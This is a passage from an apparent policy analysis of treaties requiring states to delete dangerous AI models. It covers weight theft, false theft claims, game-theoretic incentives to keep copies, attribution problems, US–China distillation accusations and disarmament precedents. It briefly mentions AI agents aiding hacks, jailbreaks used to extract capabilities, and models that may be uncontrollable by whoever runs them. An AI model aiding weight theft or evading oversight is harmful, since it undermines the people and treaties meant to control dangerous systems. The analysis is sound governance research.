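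AI agents may do more to make the older excuse believable, that a human thief took the weights. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach comparable hacking ability soon, and warns that people may deliberately use them for attacks. A small gang with such agents might then carry out thefts that RAND's scale associates with much stronger attackers. Defenders will have agents too, so theft won't necessarily become more likely, but a laboratory's 2024 security rating would be a poor guide to who could steal its weights now.

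### What better security would change

Better security makes real theft rarer and false claims of theft harder to believe, so even a modest improvement would help a treaty. In the earlier example of 2,000 treaty parties, cutting the chance of theft from 30% to 10% would raise the share of surfaced models that point to a kept copy from 30% to 54%.

This would make it harder for other governments to believe the few remaining honest victims, which would hurt a state that guarded its model well but lost it to an exceptionally capable thief.

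New defences don't reduce the chance that a model was stolen before they existed. Suppose thieves have a 10% chance of taking a model in each of its first three years, and better security then cuts the chance to 1% a year for the next two. The chance of a theft over the five years is 29%, and the chance of one in the first three years alone is 27%. A party that wants to invent a theft can therefore claim it happened before security improved.

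Better security doesn't rule out a theft that happened before it was introduced. OpenAI said after the July incident that it was further controlling access to model weights, which may well protect its later models but wouldn't recover a copy taken earlier. If a model was trained entirely behind strong defences, its developer can't blame a theft on earlier weak security. Claims of theft should therefore become less believable as older models become obsolete, provided that security improves and attackers don't improve faster.

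### Weak security on purpose

A state that plans to cheat on the treaty may not want better security. It could leave its laboratories badly defended, keep a secret copy of the weights somewhere safe, and later say that anyone could have stolen the model.

A state that weakens its security to make a claimed theft believable risks a real one. The declared copies contain the same weights as the secret one, so a rival who steals them gets the same model. A state that keeps a banned model presumably hopes to have something that others have given up, and it would be risking that advantage to make its cover story believable. The risk lasts until the declared copies are deleted, so the plan makes most sense for a state that expects its rivals to have the model anyway, or that weakens its security only shortly before the deadline.

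It could instead pretend to be careless, for example by letting an audit describe poor defences while guarding the weights well. Real thieves would then find the weights harder to reach than they expected. But the engineers who run the defences would know the audit was wrong, and any of them could expose the lie.

Other governments would struggle to prove that a security weakness was deliberate. Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* reports that OpenAI dismissed some of the staff who worked on insider risks. Companies reorganise such teams for many ordinary reasons, so if a laboratory did the same thing six months before a deletion deadline, outsiders could only guess at the motive.

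Exaggerating a minor breach takes less planning. Large developers suffer security incidents that don't involve weights. Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* reports that OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to user data after an attack on TanStack, an open-source software library. Such an incident has a real date, a real intruder and press coverage, so a cheater would only have to add the false claim that weights were also stolen.

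Proof of a breach shouldn't by itself persuade anyone that a model was stolen. Suppose only one in 20 confirmed intrusions at AI laboratories leads to theft of the weights. With the other numbers from the earlier example, if the model surfaced, there would still be a 69% chance that a copy had been kept. That chance would fall considerably if the intruders had reached the machines that held the weights, so other governments should ask about that before they ask how serious the break-in looked.

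The developer's statements at the time of a breach also limit how far it can exaggerate the breach later. A company that announced in March that intruders never got near its weights will find it awkward to claim in November that they took them. The later claim wouldn't contradict the company's earlier account if that account said nothing about weights.

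## Why would an honest party delete a model that a thief still has?

Theft also hurts a party that never meant to cheat. Suppose two rival states sign a deletion treaty. One built the world's strongest model, and the other is six months behind but has secretly stolen a copy. On deletion day both certify that they hold no banned model. If only the builder is telling the truth, the thief now has the model and the builder doesn't. The builder was at least even with its rival before the treaty, so complying has put it behind.

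A pause on training is easier to reverse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that when states can verify each other's compliance, the first to defect may gain little, because the other side can abandon the agreement as soon as it notices. A state that has erased its best model can't respond so quickly. It would have to train the model again while the thief was already using it. (A sealed copy in escrow would shorten the delay.)

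Inspections don't remove the incentive to keep a model that a thief still has. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, points out that verification doesn't change the payoffs of an arms treaty, so each side would still defect if the other did. A government may sincerely want everyone to delete their models but not want to be the only one that does. Governments have argued similarly about destroying the last smallpox stocks.

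### When keeping a copy pays

A simple rule compares the value of a kept copy with the expected penalty for keeping it. Keeping pays when

tL + (1 − t)g > qS

Here *t* is the chance that a rival holds a stolen copy. *L* is the value to the party of having its own copy if the rival has one, and *g* is the value if the rival has none. *q* is the chance that other governments discover the kept copy and attribute it to the party, and *S* is the resulting penalty, including sanctions and whatever the party loses if the treaty collapses.

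Suppose L is 10, g is 4 and S is 20. These numbers are invented, but L is larger than g because a government would miss its model most if a rival were using the same one against it.

| Situation | t | q | Value of keeping | Expected penalty | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft and no excuse | 0 | 0.30 | 4 | 6 | Delete |
| Suspected theft that other governments don't know about | 0.5 | 0.30 | 7 | 6 | Keep |
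| False theft claim that others find plausible | 0 | 0.15 | 4 | 3 | Keep |
| Suspected theft that others also find plausible | 0.5 | 0.15 | 7 | 3 | Keep |

Without a theft, the party does better to delete the model, because keeping it is worth 4 and the expected penalty is 6. After a suspected theft, the value of keeping rises to 7, because there is an even chance that the rival has the model. The expected penalty also falls to 3, because the party now has an excuse. For example, if a kept copy has a 50% chance of surfacing, a plausible theft might cut the chance that governments then blame the party from 60% to 30%, which would halve q.

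In this example, either change alone would make keeping the copy the better choice. A party that privately suspects a theft does better by keeping its copy even if it can't use the theft as an excuse, though only by 7 to 6. A party that has lost nothing but can tell a convincing story also does better by keeping, by 4 to 3. The same rule therefore applies to a frightened victim and an ordinary cheat, and outsiders may not be able to tell them apart.

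Tougher penalties could restore the incentive to delete, but the penalty needed to deter the party rises from about 13 before the theft to about 47 afterwards. Other governments may hesitate to punish so harshly when they aren't sure the party is guilty.

The result depends on L being larger than g. Some governments might value a copy most when nobody else has one, because it would give them a lead over everyone. With L at 4 and g at 10, keeping a copy would already be the better choice before any theft, by 10 to 6, so the treaty would be at risk even without thieves. A suspected theft would lower the value of the copy to 7. The rule also assumes that a party caught with a copy has already had its full benefit. If discovery wiped out that benefit, the value of keeping the copy after a theft would fall from 7 to about 6, which is still twice the expected penalty.

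*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a similar gamble more fully, though it concerns secretly advancing AI rather than hiding weights. A country that cheats while its rival complies has limited time to break out ahead. If monitors catch it in time, it gets only what it would have had in an open race. In the paper's example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating no better than complying. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time. By the paper's formula, cutting that to 10% would take roughly six times as much monitoring, and countries might refuse to join a treaty that required so much.

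That threshold assumes the rival is complying, which a robbed party has reason to doubt. Even with enough monitoring to deter cheating, the game-theoretic model has another stable outcome in which both countries advance, because neither would gain by stopping alone. A suspected theft could push two governments towards that outcome even if both would have preferred to comply.

### If the model endangers whoever runs it

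The case for keeping a copy is much weaker if the model is dangerous to its own user. A state gains little from matching a rival's model if neither of them can control it. If L is only 1 and the other numbers after the theft stay the same, keeping is worth 2.5 against an expected penalty of 3, so deletion is again the better choice. The value of a sole copy would probably fall too, since the danger doesn't depend on who else has the model. If g is also 1, keeping is worth only 1 against the same expected penalty of 3.

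An honest victim's best reason to delete is probably that the model may be uncontrollable. If the thief runs such a model, the victim will suffer whether or not it has its own copy, and running a second copy would add a second source of danger. The victim might still want a copy to study what it was facing, so L wouldn't necessarily fall to zero.

The argument works only if leaders believe that the model is dangerous. Barnett expects them to disagree about how risky it would be to use such a model. He thinks the temptation might be especially strong with models that can automate AI research, because their danger is less obvious than that of a model that could directly cause harm. A government that sees such a model mainly as a faster way to do research will put L much closer to 10 than to 1. The victim must also guess what the thief believes, because a thief that considers the model safe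 is more likely to run it.

### What a thief can do with the weights

A thief has to run a stolen model to use it, and large models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At four bits each, these parameters take up 1.5 terabytes. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, so a thief would have to compress the model further or find more memory. This obstacle is not large, and many dangerous models may be smaller.

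The number of chips matters more for how much work the model can do. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. Suppose 100,000 chips can run a million copies. A hidden cluster of 16 chips could then run about 160. If each problem took a hundred times as much computation, the cluster could run only one or two copies.

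Ord argues that stolen weights are less valuable when a model's ability comes largely from long computation at the time of use, because the thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for that computation. A thief that used the model as widely as companies use today's leading models would spend far more on running it than the owner spent on training it.

However, some harmful uses need very little computing power. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes a test of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A thief with a better model and a few chips could do serious damage without running thousands of copies.

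A shortage of chips would also hold back a criminal gang more than a major power. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips and might refuse to let anyone count the chips in military data centres. So L should be lower when the suspected thief is a gang or a small state than when it is a rival with its own large data centres.

### How fast stored weights lose value

Rivals may soon have a comparable model anyway, in which case a stolen copy adds little. One way to estimate how soon is to measure how far open models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open model's score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

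Other measurements give gaps of similar length. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models had trailed by four months on average since January. The gap may be somewhat longer for hacking, one of the abilities that governments worry about most. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a gap of four to seven months for two other open models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

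If those gaps persisted, a typical closed model would give its owner or a thief an exclusive advantage for less than a year. After that, anyone could download a model about as good, so L and g would both be close to zero. But Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A deletion clause would probably cover some unreleased models, and open developers might take longer to match those.

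The cost of replacing a model also falls quickly. Ord, using figures from 2024, estimates that it falls by about a factor of four each year because of better algorithms and cheaper chips. At that rate, GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, could be reproduced for about $20 million after one year and $5 million after two. Barnett estimates that better algorithms alone reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

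If the value of a kept copy also fell by a factor of four a year, the value of 7 in the earlier example would drop below the expected penalty of 3 after about seven months. A party might be tempted to keep its copy on deletion day but see little point in having it a year later. Replacement cost is only a rough guide to a copy's value, though, since an old model may still be good enough to break into a power company.

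Old weights can also become more capable. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes how smaller models can imitate larger ones by using more computation on each task. By Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual computation might perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP. Ord adds that many techniques stop helping well before that point, although developers were quickly finding better ones. A party that hides a model today may later learn how to make it more capable, if it has the chips.

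A more serious problem with relying on weights to go out of date is that all these rates come from a world without a treaty. An agreement strict enough to make states delete their best models would probably also restrict the training of new ones, as MIRI's draft does. Open developers would then stop catching up, and the better the treaty worked, the longer a kept or stolen copy would hold its value. A copy hidden on the first day might still be among the strongest models in the world five years later.

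### What would the thief do?

Whether the victim deletes its model depends partly on what it expects the thief to do. The thief could declare the stolen copy, delete it silently or keep it. Declaring it would help the victim most, because inspectors could then watch the thief destroy it. The victim would then have less reason to keep its own copy, although the thief might still have another.

A state can't declare a stolen model without admitting to espionage. Developers of closed models don't give their weights to foreign governments, so a state that had them would need to explain how it got them. Investigators would ask who took the file, when, through which computers and what else the thieves had taken. Honest answers might expose an agent who still worked at the laboratory, or a hacking method that the state was using elsewhere. They could also put people at risk of prosecution. In 2024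 the United States indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

Governments have been unwilling to accept blame even for distillation. In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation and called it a critical part of China's AI industrial policy, CyberScoop reported. China replied that the accusations were "groundless" and showed double standards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'* (2026). An innocent government would have said the same, so the denial is not evidence of guilt. But it does suggest that any government would find it awkward to announce a few months later that it had stolen a rival's weights.

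A thief that secretly deletes its copy avoids confessing to the theft, but the victim doesn't know the copy is gone. The victim still sees a 50% chance that the thief has one, so keeping its own copy still looks better by 7 to 3. The thief has given up something valuable without making the victim any more likely to comply. Its only direct gain is that nobody can catch it with the file.

The thief will therefore often prefer to keep the copy. Suppose it has the same values as the victim and thinks there is a 10% chance that the victim has kept its own copy. The stolen copy is then worth 4.6 to the thief. Inspectors are unlikely to find it, because the thief never listed the model among its own and possibly nobody else knows about the theft. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected penalty is 2. Deletion is the better choice only if that chance exceeds 23%.

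Distrust makes this worse. If the thief thinks there is a 50% chance that the victim has kept a copy, the stolen copy is worth 7 to it instead of 4.6. Each side's suspicion then gives the other a reason to cheat. A criminal gang is easier to predict, because it has signed no treaty and can sell the model.

### Will only one side comply?

Some American critics of AI treaties expect this outcome even without a theft. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts would make the United States obey a treaty, while China's leaders would make sure that nobody obeyed it there. They say China favours AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a milder commentary from a Washington think tank, supports talks but opposes binding limits, because a party that secretly broke them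 would gain an edge over one constrained by them.

In the decision rule's terms, these critics think q and S are high for the United States and low for China. Dodge and Hochberg's best historical example concerns S. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to enforce it, and a high chance of discovery doesn't deter violations if no penalty follows.

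Dodge and Hochberg have weaker evidence about China's intentions. They infer these mainly from China's record on trade agreements and from the conduct of Germany and the Soviet Union, which were different states under different treaties. They also say that China is behind in the hardware needed to run advanced models. If so, it could do less with stolen weights than an equally equipped rival, and the theft would harm an American victim less. They would rather widen the hardware gap through export controls than sign any agreement.

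Whatever one thinks of China's character, a simpler reason to expect theft to hurt the United States more is that the strongest closed models are American. The strongest open models are Chinese, and anyone can download those without stealing them. Under a deletion treaty, American negotiators would therefore have more to fear from past thefts than Chinese negotiators would, at least until Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights.

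Supporters of a pause reply that they have never asked one country to stop alone. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an essay written as a dialogue, the supporter grants that China might sign and secretly defect, but complains that opponents keep attacking a unilateral pause that almost nobody wants. That is a fair answer to critics who overlook that the pause would be mutual, but it doesn't help an honest victim much. A treaty can bind both sides equally, but if only the victim complies, the thief has the only copy.

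A more promising reply is that limits on computing make retained weights matter less. Someone who hides a model but can't get many chips can run only a few copies of it and can't train a successor. Barnett partly agrees. He thinks dangerous amounts of extra computation may be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring, but that it may be too difficult to monitor every small cluster able to run a dangerous model.

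A kept copy has already been trained, so only limits on running it can reduce its value. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of proposals for governing AI models while they run, describes a growing view that limits on training computation are useful for a first screening but insufficient on their own, because a model can gain ability from computation after training.

Those limits could make deletion the better choice even if a kept copy still had some value. In the earlier example, suppose a shortage of chips cut L from 10 to 3 and g from 4 to 2. Keeping would then be worth 2.5 after a suspected theft, just below the expected penalty of 3, so the victim would do better to delete. But the victim has to believe the limits bind the thief too. If it suspects its rival has a hidden data centre, L will stay high however few chips the victim has.

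## When does it pay to accuse another state?

A state that believes a rival has stolen its model can publicly accuse the rival, whether it deletes its own copy or hides it. But a state that has had nothing stolen can make the same accusation, and a deletion treaty might reward it for doing so.

### Three accusations

The owner of a model can accuse a rival of stealing it. If an owner claims to have deleted its model, any party can accuse it of keeping the model. Once an owner has blamed a thief, other parties can respond that the theft claim is false. No published study of AI treaties appears to compare these accusations, so the table rests on reasoning about incentives.

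| Accusation | What the accuser may gain | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| "You stole our model" | Permission to keep a copy, a reason to withdraw, sanctions on a rival | Admitting weak security, exposing intelligence sources, inspectors in its own laboratories |
| "You kept yours" | Sanctions on a rival, inspections of its sites, a reason to withdraw | Exposing intelligence sources, a demand for the same inspections at home |
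| "Your theft claim is false" | The owner loses its excuse, and a real thief escapes suspicion | Exposing intelligence sources, wronging an honest victim |

An accusation of model theft could gain the accuser more than any other accusation, because it could let the accuser keep a copy of the model. The accuser might ask to delay deletion or to take its sealed copy out of escrow. To make its case, though, it would have to let outsiders examine the computers that held the weights. Inspectors looking for an intruder might find an undeclared checkpoint, so a party that has secretly kept a copy takes a larger risk than an honest victim does.

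The difficulty in accusing another state of keeping its weights is likely to be protecting the source of the information, since the accuser doesn't have to open its own laboratories, at least at first. Suppose an agent reports that a banned model is stored in a particular military vault and that six people know about it. If the accuser asks inspectors to open that vault, the other government has six suspects. The accuser can protect its agent by not naming the location, but then other governments have only its word to go on.

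The hardest accusation to support is that another state's theft claim is false, because the accuser would need to know almost everything that had left the owner's network. Usually it could only point to a flaw in the story, such as an impossible date. The alleged thief knows best whether a theft took place, but it would deny even a true claim, so other governments learn very little from its denial.

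### Why the accused can't clear itself

A party accused of keeping a model can't prove that it has no copy, and inspectors can't verify deletion, because a drive might always be somewhere they haven't searched. A suspected thief has the same problem. If the owner accuses another state of theft and that state accuses the owner of keeping the model, inspectors could search both countries, find nothing and still not know whether either was lying.

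The accused state could invite inspectors in, but this helps only if the inspectors can go where a cheating state wouldn't want them. Refusing is ambiguous, since a government with no banned model may still want to keep foreigners out of its weapons laboratories. If 90% of guilty states and 60% of innocent ones would refuse, an accuser who put the chance of guilt at 20% should raise it to only about 27% after a refusal.

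### Why a real victim may stay silent

Some victims never find out that they were attacked, and even an attack that breaks machinery can go unrecognised. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes the case of Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant malfunction for more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, bad engineering or sabotage at home, and European security researchers eventually found the worm. Copying a file breaks nothing, so a victim would have even less chance of noticing a theft of weights.

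A victim that knows who attacked it may still say nothing. In *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, Edwards, Furnas, Forrest and Axelrod (2017) model that decision as a game in which one player chooses whether to attack and the other then chooses whether to blame it. Blame hurts the attacker only if the attacker is vulnerable, which means roughly that the victim can identify it convincingly and has a workable way to punish it. Blaming an attacker that isn't vulnerable leaves the victim worse off. The victim may not know whether the attacker is vulnerable, and the attacker may not know how much the victim knows.

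In Edwards and colleagues' game, a victim sometimes does best to tolerate an attack. Suppose the victim gains 4 from successful blame and loses 6 from failed blame. It should then accuse the attacker only if it puts the chance that the attacker is vulnerable to blame above 60%. Edwards and colleagues also find that a mischievous third party or an accident can upset peace.

Their game fits the government of a robbed laboratory quite well. That government may be certain that a nuclear-armed rival has the weights and still have no punishment it dares to use. An accusation would also reveal that the victim had noticed the theft, which might end a useful chance to watch what the thief was doing. Other parties to the treaty might suspect the victim of preparing an excuse to keep its own copy. So even a victim that noticed the theft at once might say nothing until the model surfaced.

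### How one suspect shelters another

Edwards and colleagues consider one attacker and one victim, but when a model surfaces there are at least two suspects, the owner and a thief. Baliga and colleagues study a defender who faces several possible attackers. At most one of them gets a chance to attack, and it chooses whether to do so. The defender then sees some evidence, such as which servers were involved and how the malicious code was written, and decides whom to punish, if anyone. The evidence is unreliable, so the defender may see an attack when there was none, miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker.

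An attacker gains some private benefit from attacking and loses 1 if the defender punishes it. The defender gains *y* from punishing a guilty attacker and y − 1, a loss, from punishing an innocent one. If β is the probability that a given attacker is guilty in light of the evidence, punishing it is worth

βy + (1 − β)(y − 1) = y − (1 − β)

The defender therefore punishes when *y* is greater than 1 − β, the chance that the attacker is innocent. If *y* is 0.25, the defender has to be more than 75% sure that the attacker is guilty.

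If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender will suspect that attacker more, and the others less, whenever it detects an attack. The others then face less punishment, so they attack more too. American authorities believe that Russian military hackers exploited this at the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics, when they routed an attack through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a prime suspect because of its earlier hacking. Wolitzky told MIT News that focusing on the most likely culprits "could be a big mistake."

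Thieves can protect a cheating owner from punishment in the same way. In the earlier example, each surviving copy has a 50% chance of surfacing. Suppose governments punish an owner only when they are more than 75% sure that it kept a copy. If thieves take 2% of models, a surfaced model justifies punishment once about 6% of owners cheat. If thieves take 30%, that threshold rises to about 44%.

A bad reputation can help a state too. Baliga and colleagues find that an impostor prefers to imitate attackers who are aggressive and easy to identify, because the defender will readily believe the false trail. A state with that reputation can then claim it was framed, even when it wasn't. If a model surfaced on servers that a known hacking power had used before, that power could blame an impostor.

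Better evidence often reduces all these problems. In the model, fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks whose source is clear. But some improvements in evidence weaken deterrence. Baliga and colleagues give the example of a defender who learns that one country's hackers sometimes leave a distinctive snippet of code. Finding the snippet makes the defender certain that the country attacked, but not finding it leaves more doubt than before, because an attack by that country might well have contained it. In their numerical example, the chance of retaliation after an ambiguous attack falls from two thirds to one third, and the chance that the country attacks rises from a quarter to a third.

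The same could happen under a deletion treaty. If investigators learned to recognise a trace that kept copies often carry, a surfaced copy without it would look more like a stolen one, and careful cheats would benefit.

Baliga and colleagues also find that when a defender can commit to a punishment policy in advance, attackers attack no more often than they would without that commitment, and usually less. The best policy is harsher after some kinds of evidence but may be milder after the most ambiguous kinds. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, find that a defender who can't reliably identify attackers sometimes does better by sending noisy signals about its power to retaliate than by being fully open about it.

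The 2020 model differs from a deletion treaty in two important ways. In the model, only one attacker can be responsible for an attack, so evidence against one suspect helps to clear the others. But under a treaty, an owner and a thief can both hold copies of the same file, so proof that the thief has one doesn't clear the owner. The model's defender also loses by punishing an innocent suspect, whereas a treaty party might welcome sanctions on an innocent rival.

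### When a false claim pays

A party that is thinking of inventing a theft has to compare what it gains if the story holds with what it loses if the story fails. A false claim pays when

(1 − r)B > rF

A false claim of theft is worth making only if *r* < *B* / (*B* + *F*), where *r* is the chance that an inquiry exposes the claim, *B* is the gain if none does, and *F* is the penalty if one does. With invented values of 5 for *B* and 12 for *F*, *r* must be below about 0.29.

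Skilled investigators can't push *r* above that level if they examine too few claims. If they examine only half of all claims and expose half of the false ones they examine, *r* is 0.25 and a party still gains by lying. A smaller reward lowers the level *r* must reach. If a claim of theft brought a party only some sympathy, worth 2, the party would no longer gain by lying once *r* reached about 0.14.

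The same test suggests that "you kept yours" may be the safest lie. Nobody can disprove it, so the accuser's only risk is that somebody will show its evidence was forged. An accuser that cites secret intelligence and declines to publish it might face an *r* of 0.05. With *F* still at 12, the lie would then be worth telling for any gain above about 0.6.

Harsher penalties would deter liars, but they could also silence honest victims. Suppose an inquiry wrongly condemns one true claim in ten, and that admitting a theft costs the victim 2 in embarrassment and exposed secrets. With *F* at 12, an honest claim brings an expected gain of 4.5 for an expected cost of 3.2, so the victim speaks. If *F* rises to 30, the cost rises to 5 and the victim keeps quiet. (Liars also have to admit to weak security. Counting that cost against them lowers their threshold from 0.29 to about 0.18 when *F* is 12.)

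### What did the United States accuse Chinese companies of taking?

American officials made a series of accusations against Chinese AI companies in 2026. None concerned a treaty, but they give some idea of how the two governments would conduct a dispute over stolen weights. News reports differ on what the companies allegedly took.

On April 23 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal agencies a memorandum about the distillation of American AI models. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he wrote of foreign entities "cracking into" American networks to extract frontier models, which sounds like a theft of weights. But in the passages that Asia Times quotes, he describes tens of thousands of proxy accounts and the use of jailbreaks,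 which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, to "extract capabilities from American AI models". He adds that the resulting models don't match the full performance of the originals, whereas stolen weights would match it exactly.

The accusations became more specific in July, when the White House said Moonshot AI had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Kratsios condemned only large-scale, covert distillation campaigns and called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

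The NSA, CISA and FBI gave a much fuller account on September 8 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The tokens are pieces of the models' answers. The companies allegedly got them through ordinary programming interfaces, cloud providers and a grey market of proxies known as transfer stations. They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

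The agencies accuse the companies of copying outputs, and their summary of the charges doesn't allege that anybody took weights. Their list of models even includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights Moonshot had no need to steal because OpenAI lets anyone download them.

Some of the agencies' dates are puzzling. They write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Yet R1 came out in early 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and been careless with the dates. That wouldn't make the whole accusation false, but a mistake that anyone can check gives the accused an easy reply. Such a mistake would do more damage in a treaty dispute, where the date of a theft could decide who was in breach.

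The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that the government ordered them. An accuser under a treaty would probably need to show more, since the treaty would bind governments.

### How did China reply?

Two Chinese ministries responded on September 9. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports but urged the United States to stop making unfounded accusations, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). She attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance and open cooperation.

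Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations had no legal basis. The spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that AI companies everywhere use to learn from one another's models, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but also offered constructive talks on AI between equals.

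Much of this defends distillation and doesn't dispute what the six companies did. In April the Chinese Embassy had been blunter, calling the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Under a deletion treaty, a government accused of holding stolen weights could hardly defend that as a common industry practice. It would have to deny having them, and it couldn't prove that.

American officials had something to gain from these accusations. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 22, the day before the White House memo. The bill would require assessments of such extraction and a public list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. TechRadar reports that the State Department also asked its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments.

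The accusation seems to have done little immediate diplomatic damage. Axios warned in April that it could complicate President Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing, but the two governments still agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Accusing a treaty partner of hiding a banned model would be far more serious, so it might do much more damage.

### Would either side keep its word?

American sceptics can cite the agencies' account as new evidence. If it is accurate, Chinese companies evaded regional blocks and broke terms of use for almost two years while their government probably knew. A government that tolerated this might also tolerate a hidden model, which would fit Dodge and Hochberg's expectation that China will sign an AI treaty and cheat. But breaking an American company's terms of use is very different from breaking a treaty, and nothing in the account suggests that Beijing had promised to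 stop distillation.

China also has selfish reasons to comply. Because the strongest closed models are American, a treaty requiring their deletion would remove a lead that China has struggled to close. If other governments caught China with a hidden copy, the United States would have grounds to leave the treaty and rebuild its models, probably with more computing power than China has. Beijing's interest in preserving the treaty is more reassuring than its spokespeople's statements about cooperation.

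China's Commerce Ministry believes Washington wants a monopoly on computing power and data and is trying to keep other countries from sharing in the benefits of AI. A deletion treaty wouldn't remove that worry, because if both countries erased their best models but the United States kept its advantage in chips, it could train replacements sooner once the treaty ended.

Many in China also see the accusations as an excuse for restrictions that Washington wants anyway. A page from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the April memo as part of "a new round of technology controls" and points to American unease about China's open models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, reports experts' warnings that politicised curbs will split the world's innovation system. Someone who sees the distillation dispute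 this way would expect American claims of stolen weights to be another excuse for restrictions.

Other American actions could deepen the distrust. The United States and Israel used cyberattacks to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, as Baliga and colleagues note, so Chinese generals might fear that a list of sites given to inspectors would be used to choose targets. In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. That may be a sensible defence, but Chinese officials could see it as official advice to deceive Chinese customers.

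The United States left the Iran deal openly, so its withdrawal is weak evidence about whether it would secretly keep a banned model. Xinhua and Global Times are state media and present their government's case, just as the American agencies present theirs. But a Chinese negotiator could distrust a deletion treaty without expecting secret cheating, because Washington could wait until China had erased its models, announce a theft that nobody could disprove, and withdraw.

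The two governments' fears could easily reinforce each other. If Americans expect China to cheat and accuse it on thin evidence, Chinese officials will see the accusation as the pretext they expected. If China then keeps inspectors out of its military sites, Americans will take the refusal as a sign that it is hiding something.

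## What happened when banned weapons or deleted files turned up again?

Governments and companies have had to account for weapons, viruses and data that were supposed to be gone. No government has yet had to explain why a banned AI model survived its deletion date, but seven of these earlier disputes are similar enough to be useful. Some of the parties had lied, while others were telling the truth, or most of it, but couldn't prove it.

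### Iraq's secret destruction

Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but could not prove it over the next twelve years. The UN Security Council had adopted Resolution 687 on April 3, 1991, after the Gulf War, and it created a body of inspectors, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), for the work. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, the resolution required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres, declare all of them within 15 days, and let international inspectors supervise their destruction.

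Iraq's first declarations were false. Iraq listed 48 missiles but left out another 85, about two thirds of its force, and denied having any biological weapons programme. In late June 1991 Iraqis fired warning shots over inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The inspectors still got photographs suggesting that Iraq was hiding equipment for enriching uranium.

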